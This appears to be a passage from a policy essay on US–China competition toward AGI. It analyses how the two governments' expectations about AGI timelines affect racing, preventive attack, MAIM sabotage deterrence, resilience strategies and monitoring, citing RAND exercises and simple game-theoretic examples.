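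Smaller attacks are harder to rule out. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations among the possible methods, and notes that some would cost the attacker very little. In the example, an operation with a 10 per cent chance of saving the laggard from a loss of 40 is worth carrying out at a cost of up to 4. If nobody can trace the operation, the threat of retaliation won't deter the laggard.

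### When both sides expect AGI soon

The argument that two believers are the most dangerous pair has four premises:

1. Each state expects whoever gets AGI first to gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. Each thinks that the other expects this too and could get there soon.
3. Each can get there sooner by doing less safety work.
4. Neither trusts the other to hold back.

Both rivals will therefore cut their safety work and deploy as early as they can, which is the most intense form of the preemption game.

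The argument depends on the fourth premise, because the other three can all be true of two states that hold back. In the examples based on Tan's model and on Abraham and colleagues' model, believers who fear a shared catastrophe can race or wait, depending on what each expects of the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, racing risks a war between great powers as well as a loss of control. Two governments that both accepted this would each have a reason to negotiate, which is not true of any other pair.

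Mistrust is still reasonable to expect. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and technology firms, a race generally develops. The game's developers report that the firms stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Teams playing governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the front-runner from deploying. Players don't face the real consequences of war, so the game is better evidence of which moves come readily to mind than of how often real governments would make them.

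Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a fast race is bad. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners, and that the consequences grow as the systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Her argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but two states that each expect a decisive prize have good reasons to hide their progress. A fast, secretive race would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also leave less time for safety work.

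Preventive attack is also most likely between two believers. The laggard expects to lose its security within a few years. If the front-runner gets AGI, it expects the laggard to follow and may want to prevent that. Brundage adds that a state that thought its rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike first. However, two believers avoid a late scramble, since both have already started. They are also less likely to end up with one dominant state, unless a small lead is enough to win everything.

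### When only the front-runner expects it

Some of the theory makes a lone believer look safe. It can take its time, because its rival isn't about to move. The argument that this is really the worst combination is about what happens later:

1. While the sceptic doubts AGI, it neither bargains over it nor prepares for it.
2. The front-runner's lead grows in the meantime.
3. The sceptic changes its mind when the lead is already large but not yet decisive.
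4. The front-runner cannot make a binding promise about how it will use its power.

The former sceptic then has to sprint, attack or submit, and it has very little time to choose.

The outcome depends on when the sceptical laggard changes its mind. Suppose the front-runner is five years from a decisive lead and the laggard would need three years at full speed to catch up. If the laggard is persuaded within two years, it can still join the race. If it is persuaded during the next three, it can no longer catch up, but it can still attack. If it is not persuaded within the five years, there is no scramble or attack, and the front-runner becomes dominant.

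Delaney describes a similar window for China in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) If AI progress suddenly became very fast, China might not notice until too late, and if it stayed slow, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Progress over months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond. Delaney also points out that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so American success could surprise them.

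The adoption example shows how a scramble might go. Firm A, the believer, plans to buy in year 13.9 because it knows that firm B, the sceptic, won't buy before year 17.1. If B becomes a believer, leading immediately becomes worth much more to both firms than following, and at least one of them buys immediately. The chance that both do is 5 per cent if B changes its mind in year 7, 17 per cent in year 10 and 30 per cent in year 13. So the longer B's doubt has lasted, the more likely both firms are to buy at once when it ends.

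The mere possibility that B will change its mind also makes A less patient. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of this each year, A's best date moves from year 13.9 to about year 10.5. At 20 per cent a year, it moves to about year 9.

A scramble could be worse for safety than a long race. In the example based on Tan's model, a system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe after eight years of safety research. By the same formula, the chance after three years is only 45 per cent. A former sceptic that had done no safety research before a three-year sprint would face those lower odds, unless it could copy its rival's methods.

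The best historical precedent was milder than this argument would lead us to expect. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union started a crash programme within two weeks and caught up in four years, and neither side attacked the other. But the American lead in 1945 was a few bombs, and those bombs did not help build better ones. If AI automated further AI research, the leader's advantage might grow too fast for a latecomer to catch up.

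### When only the laggard expects it, or nobody does

A believer that is behind has the most to gain from surprise. Its rival isn't hurrying, so the believer may be able to move first even if its costs are somewhat higher. The front-runner may even help by selling it chips. The danger comes when the front-runner finds out what the believer is doing, because it then has to hurry too, and it has more computers and usually a stronger military.

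RAND has rehearsed such a moment in an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. Participants first learned that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company asked for government support after passing a threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

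The participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true before they could decide how much time they had. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a real advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Participants who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

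This exercise is some of the only evidence on how expectations affect advice in a crisis, and its results agree with the theory. But the participants brought their own beliefs, and those who saw a large first-mover advantage may already have been more hawkish, so the exercise doesn't show that the belief caused the advice.

This combination would be the most dangerous only if the laggard could get close to AGI before the front-runner noticed. That seems hard while advanced AI needs huge data centres and the front-runner has more of them. A more likely problem is that the laggard might sabotage the front-runner's programme out of fear. The front-runner, which saw the programme as ordinary business, would take this as unprovoked aggression and might respond more forcefully than the laggard had expected.

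If neither government expects AGI soon, neither has much reason to race or attack. This is the safest combination if both are right. But if companies build AGI sooner than they expect, both governments may change their minds in the same week. They would then face all the pressures that act on two governments that expect AGI soon, with no inspections, safety rules or way to talk to each other in a crisis.

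### Comparing the four

| Who expects AGI soon | Too little time for safety work | Preventive attack | Late scramble | Lasting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | High, unless both hold back | Highest | Low, since both have started | Moderate |
| Only the front-runner | Low until the laggard changes its mind | Low, then high | High | Highest |
| Only the laggard | Moderate | Moderate, with a risk of misunderstanding | High, by the stronger state | Moderate |
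| Neither | Low, but governments may waste the time | Lowest | High if AGI arrives anyway | Hard to predict |

Two believers who don't trust each other are the most dangerous combination at any given moment, because only they have strong reasons to race and to attack today. The other combinations are safer while they last.

Whether a lone believer in the lead is better overall than two believers depends on whether and when its rival stops doubting. If the sceptic is bound to change its mind before the front-runner is dominant, both states will end up as believers anyway, but with a wider gap between them and less time to negotiate, so it would be better for both to believe early. If the sceptic doubts until the end, there may be no war, but one state will dominate the other. People who trust the dominant state will mind this much less than others will.

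The late change of mind therefore looks like the worst path. No model in the literature covers all of it, so this judgement combines results about separate games.

### Deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them

Some strategists hope to use the threat of preventive attack to create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly degrading its training runs and end by destroying its data centres. This expectation would deter both sides from seeking dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

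Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the front-runner. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. The second is that China is willing to take action that delays American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts the chances at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier claims hold, which gives about 25 per cent for all three.

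The first claim is about expectations, and it fails if the laggard doubts that the project will succeed. China would not threaten to sabotage a project it thought would come to nothing. MAIM therefore offers no protection when only the front-runner believes in the project, and it could take effect suddenly if the laggard changed its mind. The front-runner might not learn that it had crossed a line until the first attack.

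Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, criticized the plan soon after it appeared. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their main objections:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
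- A state that thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone hit it would not be deterred.
- Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Delaney has answers to some of these. A vague threat can deter, since Russia is cautious even though it can't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft. A state could also start with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits are. On the number of targets, Delaney notes that AI computing is currently very centralized and fairly easy to disrupt. A reply to the RAND critics in AI Frontiers rejects their description of the threat as coercive, arguing that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence.

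The strongest objection seems to be the lack of a threshold, and disagreement over timing makes that problem worse. Two states that disagree about how close AGI is will also disagree about which experiment or data centre is the last one worth tolerating. Vague threats work along NATO's borders partly because both sides can see and identify a plane.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the plan also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from getting their systems, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity and build data centres in remote places, where an attack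 would kill fewer people. Few governments would choose to leave their most valuable technology open to sabotage.

### Making the transition survivable

RAND's alternative starts by making attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The plan is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

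Mazarr makes a similar proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The two states would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other, keep pace with each other in AI, and protect their infrastructure and societies. He compares this to the real source of nuclear stability in the Cold War, which was that neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

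The commitment example shows how such measures could help. Suppose good defences would leave the laggard with a 35 per cent chance of winning after its rival got AGI, instead of 10 per cent. The front-runner could then keep the peace if the change took five years or more, rather than more than 13. This works only if the laggard has the defences. If the front-runner protects only itself, an attack on it is less likely to succeed, but the laggard is just as afraid.

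Resilience is also attractive when states disagree about timing, because a government can want it without expecting AGI. A sceptical government can pay for better cyber defences and backup power because it worries about criminals or ordinary war. If it later came to expect AGI, it would be better prepared and less desperate.

Protecting data centres, however, does not give two believers more time for safety work. It might even remove a restraint on racing, because a state whose data centres were safe from attack could race with less fear. Protection is also difficult, since an attacker needs to find only one weak point. Mueller acknowledges that it is expensive, that states have to pay for most of it in advance, and that private companies may resist the loss of efficiency.

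Mazarr's version of the plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side a decisive advantage. He thinks neither government currently expects such a moment. But American companies report that AI is doing a growing share of their research, which makes the gradual path less certain. If progress did jump, promises not to attack would be the first part of the plan to fail, because the commitment problem would return in full.

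### Whether to persuade the sceptic

Persuading the sceptic early might avoid a dangerous late change of mind, but Clark points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could also give them the beliefs that RAND associates with preventive attack. Keeping leaders uninformed is not an attractive policy either.

The danger depends largely on what the sceptic comes to believe. If the laggard in the commitment example learns that AGI is near but will take many years to change the balance of power, it gains no reason to attack. If it learns that it will lose most of its military strength within a year, fighting looks far better than peace. If it learns that AGI could destroy both sides, it may become more willing to hold back, because the larger the shared loss, the less it needs to trust its rival.

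It is therefore safer to emphasize how dangerous AGI is than how powerful it is. Mueller advises a front-runner with an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the American government has little influence over this, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment. The two messages are also hard to separate, because a government that hears AGI is powerful enough to threaten everyone may want to have it first, particularly if it thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's.

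Persuading the sceptic also has a disadvantage for the front-runner even when it works, because the front-runner must then race early instead of using its lead patiently. Doing so avoids a worse scramble later, but it is worthwhile only if the sceptic would probably have changed its mind anyway and the two can use the extra time to agree on limits. Delaney lists raising China's awareness of the risks as a sensible policy for those who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race, but not for those who prefer the race.

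Whether a rival believes a warning also depends on who gives it. Beijing already suspects that some American warnings are an attempt to hold China back. If a front-runner warned of the danger while visibly speeding up, its rival would mostly conclude that the prize was worth having. To be taken seriously, the front-runner would have to make a sacrifice itself, such as delaying a system or letting outsiders examine it.

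### Whether monitoring calms or alarms

Monitoring lets a state learn whether its rival is close to deploying, which can reassure or alarm it. In the example based on Tan's model with a prize of 30, a state should deploy at once only if it thinks the chance of being beaten is above 58 per cent. A state that puts that chance at 50 per cent therefore waits if it has no monitoring. With perfect monitoring, it learns half the time that its rival is about to deploy, and then it deploys at once.

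Now suppose the state starts out more suspicious and puts the chance at 70 per cent. It would have rushed without monitoring, but with monitoring it learns in 30 per cent of cases that it can safely wait. So monitoring calms a very suspicious state but may alarm one that was only mildly worried. This is one way to understand Tan's conclusion that verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the last stage, when one side can see that it is about to lose.

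These figures assume that each state only watches. Monitoring can do more if the two have agreed on a pause, because each then knows that the other would notice and respond if it cheated. Delaney argues that without such checks both sides would be under pressure to break out first. Such checks are hard to design. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks. These standards would make weapons easier to monitor, but a civilian laboratory could still be the first to build AGI.

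When only the front-runner is a believer, mutual inspections would show it that its rival wasn't racing, so it could spend longer on safety. But the sceptic's inspectors would see how far the front-runner had got and might become believers. If that happened early, the gap would still be small and the two states could bargain over what came next. If the first inspection took place a few months before AGI, it could itself start the race.
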